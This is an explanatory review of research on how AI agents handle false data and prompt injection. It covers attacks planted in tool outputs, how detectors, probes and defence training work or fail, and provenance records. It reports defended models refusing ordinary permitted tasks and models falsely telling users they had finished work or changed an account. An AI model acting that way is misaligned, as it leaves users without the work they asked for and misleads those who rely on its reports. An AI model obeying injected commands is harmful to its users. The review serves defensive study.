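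Warnings can also make a model decline to judge a source, even though an agent must still decide what to do with that source's data. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) measured how far models trusted people's reports when the prompt described who made them. For one model, a warning that the reports were not always accurate lowered its trust only from 0.83 to 0.77. But the warning raised the share of people it declined to assess from 34% to 72% when the description said they were Black, and from 13% to 37% when it said they were white. Telling the model to ignore the descriptions made it decline to assess between 63% and 93% of people, depending on the group.

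In Basta and colleagues' second study, the models had better evidence than the user's word. They acted as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never made the change without that confirmation, in 960 conversations each, and made it for at least 98% of verified users. One of the five was Llama, which had given in to almost every user in the first study. Ministral 3B broke the rule 58 times in 672 conversations, 45 of those times after a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke it, but told 20% of verified users that it had changed the address when it hadn't. The rule was simple, and the models could follow it without judging the user's honesty.

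### From users to tools

The pressure in these experiments came from users, and models usually give tools more weight than users, as they did in Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same difference in all nine models it tested on arithmetic. So a model that rarely gives in to users won't necessarily resist a false tool output. The timing also differs, because Basta and colleagues' users disputed an answer the model had already given, whereas a tool output often arrives before the model has answered.

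Models seem to give a tool's answer extra weight largely because of the claim that a tool produced it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a user who reported what a lookup tool had returned moved most models nearly as much as the tool itself did. Claims attributed to credible outside sources moved them far more than the user's own belief. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* likewise found that models give users more weight when they describe a calculation, while the name of the tool matters little. An attacker can write such a description into any text the agent reads. For example, an agent might be more likely to accept a new account number on a supplier's portal if it comes with a note that a bank lookup has confirmed it.

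The effect of naming a textbook probably carries over to agents too, since web pages contain many references. But an agent with a search tool can look up those references, which Basta and colleagues' models could not do.

How much a model defers to users may be a poor guide to how it treats tools. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to at least 96% of users who were wrong. But in the arithmetic tests in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, it tended to check tool outputs, while its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, largely accepted them.

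## Does resistance to one kind of bad data carry over to another?

A model can be careful with its tools but not with its users, and it may likewise be careful with errors but not with attacks. If the same skill handles both errors and attacks, developers could use a test with broken tools to find which agents also resist fraudsters, and training agents on honest mistakes would help them resist lies. Otherwise, developers have to test and train for each separately.

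If coping with errors and resisting attacks take the same skill, the models that are best at one should also be best at the other. Rank correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (unrelated orders) to −1 (the reverse order). A high correlation doesn't prove that the skill is the same, because a generally better model may do better on every test.

### Wrong calls and hostile replies

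Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, tested how nine models handled agent mistakes and planted attacks, using the same collection of tools for both. To test mistakes, they interrupted a run and added a step in which the agent made one, such as choosing the wrong tool or entering a wrong value. Entering a wrong value comes closest to bad data, because the tool then returns real information about the wrong thing, such as the wrong supplier. To test attacks, they planted one in the last tool output. An "instruction override" was meant to change the agent's task, and a "forced output" was meant to change what it told the user.

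| Model | Fall in task completion after a wrong value (points) | Overrides that succeeded | Forced outputs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 26.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.7 | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.0 | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.6 | 31.5% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 37.0% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.0 | 16.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.6 | 40.5% | 28.3% |
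| InternLM2.5-20B | 20.3 | 26.7% | 9.5% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 23.3 | 51.2% | 7.2% |

Models that recovered well from a wrong value also tended to resist overrides (a rank correlation of about 0.7) but to fall for forced outputs (about −0.55). A third attack, aimed at stealing the user's data, succeeded 78% to 99% of the time, and its success had almost no correlation with recovery. With nine models, a correlation of 0.7 or stronger, positive or negative, occurs by chance about one time in 20. The link with overrides is also partly due to the three OpenAI models, which did fairly well on both tests. Among the other six, the correlation falls to about 0.5.

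Resistance to one kind of attack doesn't carry over to the other either. Resistance to overrides and resistance to forced outputs have a correlation of −0.5, so these models have no general resistance to attack that could match their handling of mistakes. In all three open-weight families, the larger model resisted overrides better but fell for forced outputs more often. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models follow instructions better and forced outputs resemble a normal user request. A small model may also appear to resist an order because it can't carry it out.

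### Attacks that look like part of the task

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of resemblance directly in *On Task, Off Track*. If a user asks for an announcement of a 10 a.m. workshop, an obvious attack might be an instruction in the planning notes to print "HACKED", while a subtle one might be an instruction to write 11 a.m. The researchers generated subtle attacks for ten sets of reading and coding tasks and compared them with standard ones, such as orders to advertise a product. For each task, they tried three attacks of each kind on every model and recorded how often at least one of the three worked.

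Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, 3.2% of the standard attacks succeeded, compared with 36.7% of the subtle ones aimed at getting a wrong answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 0.4% and 33.0%. The seven models ranked similarly on both kinds of attack, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The main exception was Claude Opus 5, which ranked fifth on the standard attacks and second on the subtle ones. Resistance to standard attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how often subtle ones will succeed, but it may help predict which models will resist them better.

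*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared the same attack text placed in a tool's output and in the tool's description, and found that resistance in one place did not guarantee resistance in the other.

An attack that is obvious to a person may still work on an agent. *WAREX* (2025) exposed three web agents to network failures, broken page scripts and a deceptive pop-up. The agents struggled with the ordinary faults, and even the best of them clicked the pop-up 87% of the time.

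### Noise without an attacker

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with unreliable tools and users who were unclear, but no attacker. A language model wrote the noise, using a prompt tuned to make it as harmful as possible while leaving the task solvable. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%.

Two of the five kinds of tool noise are erroneous output, which resembles an honest error, and misleading output, which resembles a sales pitch. If a passenger's ticket includes one bag, an erroneous output might list three. A misleading output lists one but adds that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags for free.

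In the retail tasks, erroneous outputs lowered the success rates of 16 model versions by an average of 24 percentage points, and misleading outputs lowered them by an average of 20. Models that lost a larger share of their successes to one kind of noise also tended to lose a larger share to the other (rank correlation of about 0.6), so some resistance seems to carry over within one type of task.

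Resistance carried over much less between types of task. In the airline tasks, erroneous outputs lowered scores by less than 1 point on average, while misleading outputs lowered them by 14. For misleading outputs alone, the models' losses in the airline and retail tasks have a correlation of only about 0.1. Chance may explain part of this low correlation, because the set of airline tasks seems small. Most of the airline scores are multiples of 1/48, as they would be with four attempts at each of 12 tasks.

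Outright tool failures did the most damage even though they are easy to notice, presumably because noticing a failure doesn't supply the missing data. Models that reason before answering weren't generally more robust, and Wang and colleagues found that they often built elaborate explanations around the noise.

### Detecting an attack and detecting a wrong action

A monitor that predicts wrong actions could in principle work for both errors and attacks. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested a probe trained on about a thousand steps, all from runs without attacks. Just before a tool call, the probe reads the model's hidden state (the activations in its last layer) and estimates the probability that the call will be wrong. The researchers tested it on tasks that were not in the training data, with and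 without attacks.

They compared the probe with simpler measures of the model's uncertainty. One is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens as it writes the call. The table gives the AUC, with the probe first and entropy second:

| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.74 |
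| Prompt injection | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.70 / 0.76 |
| System override | 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.78 | 0.43 / 0.76 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.76 |

Entropy did better than the probe in all 12 comparisons, but the difference was clearly more than chance only for Qwen2.5-14B under system override. In that case, the probe ranked wrong calls as safer than right ones slightly more than half the time. Another measure, based on whether four versions of the call written by the model agree, reached 0.73 in the same case.

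The probe worked about as well under prompt injection and tool poisoning as it did without an attack. This is weaker evidence of carry-over than it seems, because a call counted as wrong if it didn't match the benchmark's reference solution. Many of the wrong calls in the attacked runs may therefore have been mistakes that the attack didn't cause.

Bhandari and Lingthep stress that detecting an attack is different from detecting a wrong action. If an agent reads an injected command but ignores it, only an attack detector should raise an alarm, and if it sends a payment to an account number that a clerk mistyped, only an action detector should. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, also from 2026, found signs in agents' hidden states that they had read an injection, but also a gap between this internal signal and the agents' actions. The nearly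 perfect probes for corrupted code outputs likewise detected bad input rather than bad decisions.

Checking an agent's uncertainty can also miss bad data, because an agent that fully believes a forged account number has no reason to hesitate before writing it into a payment.

### A tool that behaves well at first

Some hostile tools give good results until the agent relies on them, much as a manipulator passes off occasional lies as honest errors. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests defences against such tools with TRUST-Bench, a benchmark of 1,970 episodes. An agent makes three trial calls to an unfamiliar tool, and a defence then decides whether to allow a final call that has real consequences. The hostile tool looks the same as an honest one and does harm only if the final call meets a hidden condition. The benchmark also includes matched safe cases, with almost the same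 task and call, to penalise a defence that blocks everything important.

Counting an allowed call as accepted gives these results:

| Defence | Harmful calls allowed | Safe calls rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard (best version) | 4.2% | 5.0% | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 9.1% | 17.7% | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 22.2% | 80.4% | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| ToolShield and GuardAgent | 100% | 0% | – | – |

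GPT-5.4 blocked most of the harmful calls, but only because it blocked most calls of any kind. ToolShield and GuardAgent, two existing safeguards for agents, blocked nothing. VISTA-Guard, the researchers' own defence, counts warnings and inconsistencies in the trial calls and uses those counts to assess the final call. Unlike GPT-5.4, VISTA-Guard and the word-frequency classifier were trained on other episodes from the benchmark.

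VISTA-Guard needed the trial calls. A version that saw only the final call allowed 4.5% of harmful calls but rejected 89% of safe ones. On unfamiliar kinds of tool, the full system allowed 2.4% of harmful calls and rejected 25.5% of safe ones, while the word-frequency classifier allowed 1.6% and rejected 31.0%. Both have a d′ of about 2.6, so they distinguished harmful calls from safe ones about equally well, and VISTA-Guard rejected fewer safe calls because its threshold was less cautious.

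VISTA-Guard may be detecting unreliable tools in general. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the malicious tool failed two consistency checks during the trial calls, and a tool that was merely broken could fail them too. The defence would then carry over to ordinary faults, but the benchmark has no broken, non-malicious tools to test this. VISTA-Guard might also miss a malicious tool that passed every check.

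### Training against one threat

Training provides a more direct test than rankings, because researchers can train a model against one threat and measure its resistance to another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did this with models that give texts a score, including rerankers, which put search results in order. One attack made small edits to an irrelevant passage, such as misspellings and swapped words, until it ranked first. Another inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeded if the score went up. For rerankers, the success rates were:

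| Training | Small edits | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 94.2% | 21.1% |
| Against small edits | 75.6% | 23.0% |
| Against inserted text | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| Both, plus two other methods | 80.8% | 0.3% |

Training against either threat gave no protection from the other, with a partial exception for reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. Training them against inserted text also lowered the success rate of small edits from 93.3% to 85.0%. The combined training helped against both threats and slightly improved the rerankers' ordinary ranking, so robustness to several threats need not make a model worse at its normal work.

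The misspellings look like honest errors, but a program found them by searching through up to 512 rounds of edits for ones that worked. The experiment therefore compares two attacks and doesn't show whether training on real typing errors would help against either.

### One skill or several?

Agents seem to resist bad data through several narrow abilities, such as noticing an inconsistent value or refusing an order from a stranger. The evidence is against a single general skill, and it doesn't clearly support one skill for errors and another for attacks either. Resistance varies about as much between different attacks as between attacks and mistakes.

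Differences between the tests could also produce this pattern. General ability and model size can make two unrelated skills look connected, as may have happened among Xiong and colleagues' older models. This effect may be modest in newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a report on a large public competition in 2026, found only a weak correlation (−0.31) between models' scores on a hard science test and the success of attacks on them, and this could be due to chance. Robinson and colleagues also found only a weak link between skill at a task and vigilance toward advisers. Conversely, one skill can look like two when tasks differ in difficulty or in how easy the bad data is to spot. For example, an agent may catch an absurd total but miss a plausible forgery because the forgery is harder to see.

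An agent resists a single false value, such as a wrong bank account number, equally well whether a clerk or a fraudster entered it, because it reads the same text either way. Its resistance can differ only if the attacker does something a clerk wouldn't, such as choosing a number that passes the checksum, adding a note that the bank has confirmed it, or waiting for a large invoice. An experiment could keep the false number fixed and add these features one at a time. Including matched genuine changes of account would show whether the agent was getting better at telling false numbers from real ones or just refusing more payments.

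## Do defences against prompt injection make agents worse with ordinary data?

Developers mostly protect agents from prompt injection by training the model to ignore injected instructions or by filtering tool outputs before the model reads them. Almost none of the data an agent reads is malicious, so a defence that makes the agent slightly worse with ordinary data could do more harm than the attacks it stops. The reported harm ranges from none to the failure of nearly every task, depending on the defence, the model and what the researchers counted.

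### Training a model to ignore commands

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an invoice that contains an injected order. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, describe two ways of training a model to write the summary and ignore the order. StruQ puts markers around the user's instruction and around the outside data, then fine-tunes the model on about 50,000 examples. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a target answer, here the summary, one token at a time. SecAlign uses preference training (DPO), which gives the model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. If x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one, π₀ the original model and π the model in training, the training tries to lower

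−log σ(β[log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant such as 0.1. The loss depends only on how much training changes the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. If training halves the preferred answer's probability and cuts the rejected answer's to a tenth of what it was, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.62. The formula has no term that directly preserves the model's behaviour on clean text.

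Both methods train a model on thousands of examples in which it should ignore a command in outside data, and few or none in which it should follow one. A model can do well on these examples by learning never to act on guidance from a tool, which is easier than working out whose guidance the user would want it to follow. Dhouib and colleagues think models learn this shortcut. One test uses their example of a verification code sent to the user's inbox. The original Gemma-4-12B fetches the code and changes the account password, as the user asked. The defended model asks the user for the code, although it was told to complete the task without further help.

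The paper describes eleven such tasks, across two models. The original models completed all eleven, and the fine-tuned ones completed none. Models trained with SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign that takes both answers in each pair from the undefended model itself, completed five. In six of the eleven tasks, the fine-tuned model falsely reported to the user that it had finished, which is worse than asking for help.

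These tasks illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. Dhouib and colleagues picked cases where the original model succeeded and at least one defended model failed, and they wrote seven of the eleven themselves. They leave measuring how often the problem occurs to future work.

### Changes that have nothing to do with tools

Training can also change a model in ways unrelated to tool outputs. To measure this, Dhouib and colleagues took 500 general questions that Gemma-4-12B answered correctly, with no tools and no injections. They trained copies of Gemma in different ways on the same 5,000 examples, fed each copy the original's answers, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

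D = Σ_v p₀(v) log[p₀(v)/p(v)]

where p₀(v) and p(v) are the original and trained models' probabilities for token v. It is 0 if the models agree exactly. Fine-tuning produced a divergence of 0.044 and preference training 0.029. A value of 0.044 means that the tokens the original model would have chosen became about 4% less probable on average. That is a small change, and Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown it causes any failures.

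However, longer training clearly damaged another model, Nemotron-3-Nano. Doubling its SecAlign++ training cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 4.0% to 0.7%, but also cut the model's score on a test of writing short Python programs from 64.6% to 13.4%. That test involves no tools, so distrust of tool outputs can't explain the drop.

### Training a model to match itself

RAISED, the method that Dhouib and colleagues propose, is meant to avoid both problems. A frozen copy of the original model acts as a teacher and reads clean text. The copy in training, the student, reads either the same text or a version with an injection added, half of the time each. For each token i of the teacher's answer, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities by lowering

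Σ_i D(q_i ‖ p(· | h′_i))

where q_i is the teacher's set of probabilities for that token, p(· | h′_i) is the student's, and h′_i is the text the student has read so far, with or without the injection. D is the same divergence as before. This is close to the condition that Qu and colleagues set for protecting an agent's judgement, that an attacker's addition should not change the decision. On clean text, the student simply learns to stay as it was. Its divergence on the 500 questions was 0.001.

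The original model also writes the training tasks, which come with working tools and an automatic check of success. Many tasks require the agent to act on information from a tool, such as a corrected record number in an error message. Some of this guidance is worded like an injection, so the student can't rely on wording alone to spot attacks.

Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and on AgentDyn, whose tasks more often include helpful instructions from third parties. The first figure in each cell is the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the second is the share of attacks that succeeded:

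| Model and benchmark | Undefended | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDojo | 84.5% / 39.5% | 77.3% / 1.1% | 83.5% / 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDyn | 61.7% / 53.4% | 45.6% / 1.0% | 60.0% / 1.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, AgentDojo | 48.5% / 11.7% | 50.2% / 4.0% | 50.2% / 0.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, AgentDyn | 25.0% / 17.6% | 22.2% / 7.8% | 25.0% / 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDojo | 88.7% / 5.8% | 88.7% / 1.9% | 87.3% / 0.9% |
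| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDyn | 66.7% / 4.2% | 70.0% / 1.5% | 68.3% / 0.1% |

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, so Gemma completed about one fewer with RAISED and about seven fewer with SecAlign++. The shortcut would produce both the larger loss on AgentDyn, 16 points, and the lack of a loss on five other tool-use benchmarks without attacks, where Gemma's average score rose from 56.8% to 59.6% after SecAlign++ training. But SecAlign++ did little or no harm to the other two models, so the shortcut may be a serious problem only for some models.

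The training tasks account for much of RAISED's advantage. When trained on ready-made conversations about function calls, Gemma completed 79.1% of AgentDojo tasks after preference training and 80.1% after self-distillation, as this kind of matching is called. When trained on tasks it generated itself, it completed 82.2% and 83.5%, respectively. When the researchers stopped steering those tasks towards useful guidance, self-distillation reached only 80.8%. The differences are one to three tasks out of 97, averaged over three training runs, but AgentDyn showed the same pattern with wider gaps. Preference training may therefore do much less harm if its examples include tool guidance that the model should follow.

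All these attacks were fixed in advance. Dhouib and colleagues also tried a program that adapts its attacks to the model, but for most models it never found a first successful attack to build on. They rightly don't count its failure as evidence that RAISED would withstand an attacker who adapts.

### Does defence training break agents?

The subtitle of Li and Zhao's paper says that defence training breaks agents. They tested StruQ and SecAlign on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, along with Meta SecAlign, a defended model that Meta built on Llama-3.1-8B. Each agent could take up to ten steps on each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

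| Model | Valid first step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Meta SecAlign (Llama-3.1-8B) | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B with StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B with SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Many of the failures came at the first step, before the agent had read any tool output. The SecAlign models refused to act in almost half of the tasks. One was asked to find a report in the documents folder and replied that it couldn't access files, although the prompt listed tools for doing so. The StruQ models mostly produced malformed tool calls. The training must have damaged the models more generally, since they had not yet received any data to distrust.

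The training examples may be part of the cause. In the SecAlign training pair that Li and Zhao print, the user asks for a file's contents, and the file contains an order to delete everything. The preferred answer says the model cannot execute instructions from file contents, but it doesn't give the user the contents. Training a model to prefer such answers teaches it to refuse. In SecAlign++, the preferred answer does the user's task.

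The completion figures are harder to interpret. With StruQ, Llama-3-8B failed at the first step in 77% of tasks but completed 80% of them. With SecAlign, Mistral-7B started more than half of its tasks properly but completed only one. In every row, the tasks completed and the tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%, so "completed" may only mean that the agent declared itself finished in time, whether or not it was right. That would explain how Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, got a higher score than GPT-4o, which solved 83.0% of AgentDojo's tasks in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). Li and Zhao also added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs, so the data wasn't entirely ordinary.

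Meta SecAlign is the main exception to Li and Zhao's claim. Its task completion rate was one percentage point lower than Llama-3-8B's, though it wasn't built on that model. It completed 89.7% of tasks when they labelled tool outputs with the special role used for outside data in its training.

Li and Zhao also report that defence training made models easier to attack. Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of 289 difficult attacks before SecAlign training and 26.7% after it. But they had picked 160 of these attacks because undefended models refused them and defended ones didn't, so a large drop in refusals was almost certain.

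Training against injections can evidently ruin a small, old model, but the results for Meta SecAlign and for Dhouib and colleagues' newer models are good evidence that it doesn't have to.

### Detectors and false alarms

A filter checks what the model reads without changing the model itself. The simplest kind is a detector, a small classifier that scores each text and blocks it if the score is too high. Researchers measure over-defence, the blocking of harmless text, by testing detectors on harmless texts that resemble attacks. One such test, NotInject, uses harmless prompts containing words that often occur in injections. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that NotInject's creators warned it may understate over-defence on more realistic text.

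PIDS-Bench therefore includes 872 harmless prompts from public collections, selected because they discuss topics such as security or system instructions, and 600 harmless prompts written to look like attacks. The best of the detectors that Shire and Kim trained flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts in a conventional test, but it flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the written ones. When the researchers reformatted difficult harmless prompts, for example by wrapping them in JSON, a format that many tools return, it flagged 81%. The three higher rates come from deliberately difficult texts and don't estimate how often a detector would go wrong in everyday use.

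Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, because the detector gave high scores to many harmless prompts. In one training run, 32% of the awkward harmless prompts scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the written prompts but left many on the public ones, so the detectors seem to have learned what those particular examples looked like.

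Shire and Kim also tested four ready-made detectors. The table combines the share of attacks that each flagged in the conventional test with the share of awkward harmless prompts that it flagged. Counting a text as accepted if the detector lets it through gives d′ and c:

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
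| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 15.2% | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 18.0% | 0.7 | −0.6 |

DeBERTa-PI caught more than twice as many attacks as PromptGuard 2 because it flagged nearly everything, but on this mixture it was no better at telling attacks from harmless prompts.

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) combined a filter with warnings in the prompt and a check on the model's answers. Their system wrongly flagged 5.7% of 500 harmless texts, most often ones with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation. If each harmless text has an independent 5.7% chance of being flagged, an agent that reads 20 of them has about a 69% chance (1 − 0.943²⁰) of losing or delaying at least one.

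That calculation assumes false alarms are independent, but in practice they probably cluster. If they occurred only in the roughly 20% of tasks that involve technical documents, each of those tasks would have nearly six false alarms on average.

Most alarms would also be false. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is hostile and the detector catches 95% of them. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and about 5,694 of the other 99,900, so only 1.6% of its alarms are real. An alarm is still useful evidence, since it makes an attack about 16 times as probable as it was before. But a system that deletes whatever it flags would delete about 60 non-hostile outputs for every attack it stopped. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,050.

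### Cleaning an output instead of blocking it

The harm from flagging a tool's output depends on what the system does next. In Dhouib and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard 2 replaced each flagged output with a notice that the data had been omitted. Without attacks, Gemma completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's tasks with or without the filter. With attacks, the filter lowered the share of tasks completed from 64.0% to 42.9%, presumably because it removed the honest data along with the injection. An attacker could hide a record that the agent ought to see by adding a crude injection to it.

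Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer instead uses a second language model to rewrite every tool output without the suspicious parts. PromptArmor also uses a model to find and remove injections. The alternative that needs the least computation is to repeat the user's request after each tool output. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these defences with one of its own. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed when there was no attack. The GPT-4o figures come from Bhagwatkar and colleagues and the rest from Kim and colleagues.

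| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 53.6% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 30.9% | 55.7% | 58.8% |
| Sanitizer (GPT-4o) or PromptArmor (others) | 74.1% | 41.2% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| Repeated request | 85.5% | 64.9% | 67.0% | 92.8% |
| CausalArmor | – | 56.3% | 82.5% | 86.6% |

The detectors lowered agents' scores by 23 to 42 points. Kim and colleagues used ProtectAI's, which had the highest d′ of the four ready-made detectors in PIDS-Bench, so a detector that does respectably on single texts may still harm an agent that reads many. Rewriting every output lowered scores by 9 to 16 points, though the loss with GPT-4o is uncertain because each of the two scores has a margin of more than 5 points. Repeating the request had no consistent effect. It raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score by 11 points and lowered Claude Sonnet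 4's by 22.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried a second filter, the Minimizer, which removes unnecessary private information from the agent's tool calls. It sometimes removed information the task needed, and with both filters in place GPT-4o completed only 58.4% of the tasks. The Sanitizer alone had stopped every attack in AgentDojo, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues see partly as a sign that the benchmark's attacks are too weak.

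CausalArmor tries to avoid cleaning outputs that don't need it. It steps in only when the agent is about to do something consequential, such as sending a message or a payment, and it checks whether the user's request or a tool output is the main reason for that action. For an action Y and a piece of text X in the context C, the influence of X is

Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

A smaller model estimates these probabilities, and CausalArmor divides each result by the length of the action. By default, it flags a tool output that has more influence than the user's request. Suppose the agent would send a certain email with probability 0.5. If the probability is 0.01 without the user's request and 0.4 without a web page the agent has read, the request has an influence of 3.9 and the page 0.2, so CausalArmor lets the agent send the email. If the probability is instead 0.4 without the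 request and 0.001 without the page, the influences are 0.2 and 6.2, so CausalArmor flags the page. It then has another model clean the page, erases the agent's reasoning since it read the page, and lets the agent choose again.

With Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-3-Pro, CausalArmor lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 6 to 7 points, about half the drop with PromptArmor or less. Across the three models, it made these tasks take 22% to 30% longer, compared with 78% to 144% for PromptArmor. In a harder test, the attacker could read a shop assistant's conversation with a customer and alter the product catalogue. Without attacks, Gemini-3-Pro completed 71.0% of the tasks with CausalArmor and 73.6% without it. CausalArmor lowered the success rate of the attacks from 88.9% to 3.7%.

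The rule seems less suited to paying invoices. An agent can hardly guess an account number without reading it, so the portal page would influence a payment very strongly even if the page was legitimate. CausalArmor might therefore flag many genuine payments. That would do little harm as long as the cleaning model removed only commands. But the model is instructed to keep facts relevant to the user's request, so it would also keep a fraudster's account number.

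### Wrong and stale data

None of these six studies reports how often a defended agent accepts accidentally wrong or outdated data. The losses they report on ordinary tasks involve correct data, and a defence could make agents either better or worse at catching errors.

A defended agent might accept fewer wrong tool outputs because it trusts all tools less. It would then probably accept fewer correct outputs too, and a test that counted only wrong ones would miss this. The same problem has complicated research on training people to spot misinformation. Similarly, an instruction to yield only to evidence made Llama less likely to yield to users, whether they were right or wrong.

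Any such effect may be small, since even training on wrong facts themselves lowered adoption by less than five points at best.

Training could also make an agent more credulous. In a well-constructed SecAlign training example, the preferred answer ignores the injected command and treats the rest of the document as true. Such examples teach the model to ignore commands but give it no practice at doubting facts. It may learn to treat tool outputs as data, as the developers intend, without learning that data can be false.

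Stale data could be a particular problem, because warnings about it often look like commands. A notice on an old record might read "do not use this account" or "see the new version". An agent that never acts on guidance from a tool would ignore the notice and use the old record, and a filter that removes commands might delete the notice before the agent saw it. One of Dhouib and colleagues' tasks is similar. They asked Nemotron to publish a restaurant menu, and an error message gave the corrected version to publish. The original model published the corrected version, but after SecAlign++ training it published the uncorrected one in all three training runs. This is a single task that the researchers designed to expose the problem, so it shows only that the failure can happen.

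RAISED should make little difference to how an agent handles wrong or stale data, because the defended model learns to copy what the original model would have done with the same data and no injection. Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge that the defended model inherits the original's mistakes. If the original would have paid into whatever account the portal showed, the defended model probably will too.

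## What can provenance records and permission limits settle?

With only training and filters, the agent has to judge a false account number by its content. Ordinary software around the model can also record the provenance of each piece of data (where it came from, when, and who handled it) and limit what the agent may do with that data. These measures do not depend on the model recognising a lie, but they do not establish that the account number is right.

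### Signatures, timestamps and chains of custody

A program computes a digital signature from the data and a secret key that only the issuer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with a matching key that the issuer publishes. If even one digit of the data changes after signing, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that exactly this data was signed with the secret key, but not that the data is true. If a clerk mistypes an account number before the supplier signs the record, the signature is still valid. It is also valid if a fraudster signs a false number with a stolen key or enters it into a system that signs automatically.

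A signature from the supplier's portal would therefore not help with the disputed account number, because the portal would sign whatever number it held. Signatures help more against impersonation. Suppose the new number had arrived by email from a supplier that signs all its messages, and the prior probabilities were the same as before. If nine in ten such frauds use a forged message rather than a stolen login, a valid signature would lower the probability of fraud after the checksum from 4.2% to 0.4%.

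A date that an author types into a document is only a claim. For better evidence, an outside timestamping service can sign a short fingerprint of the document together with the current time, which shows that the document existed by then. It doesn't show when anyone last checked the facts, and an old record can get a new timestamp today. (Replay and freeze attacks call for one-time numbers and expiry dates as well.)

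A chain of custody lists everyone who has held the data and what each did with it. If every holder signs what came in and what went out, a later reader can find where a number changed. Suppose the supplier's signed record ends in 41 and the accounting firm's signed copy ends in 47. The change happened at the firm, but the signatures don't show whether an employee changed it by mistake or on purpose. The chain also contains no evidence about mistakes or lies that came before the first record.

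### Labels that follow the data

An agent copies, summarises and combines what it reads, so a record of origin is useful only if it survives those steps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, describes such a record as a graph. The nodes are the steps the agent took and pieces of data such as tool outputs and stored memories. The links show how the nodes are related, for example that the agent derived a summary from an email.

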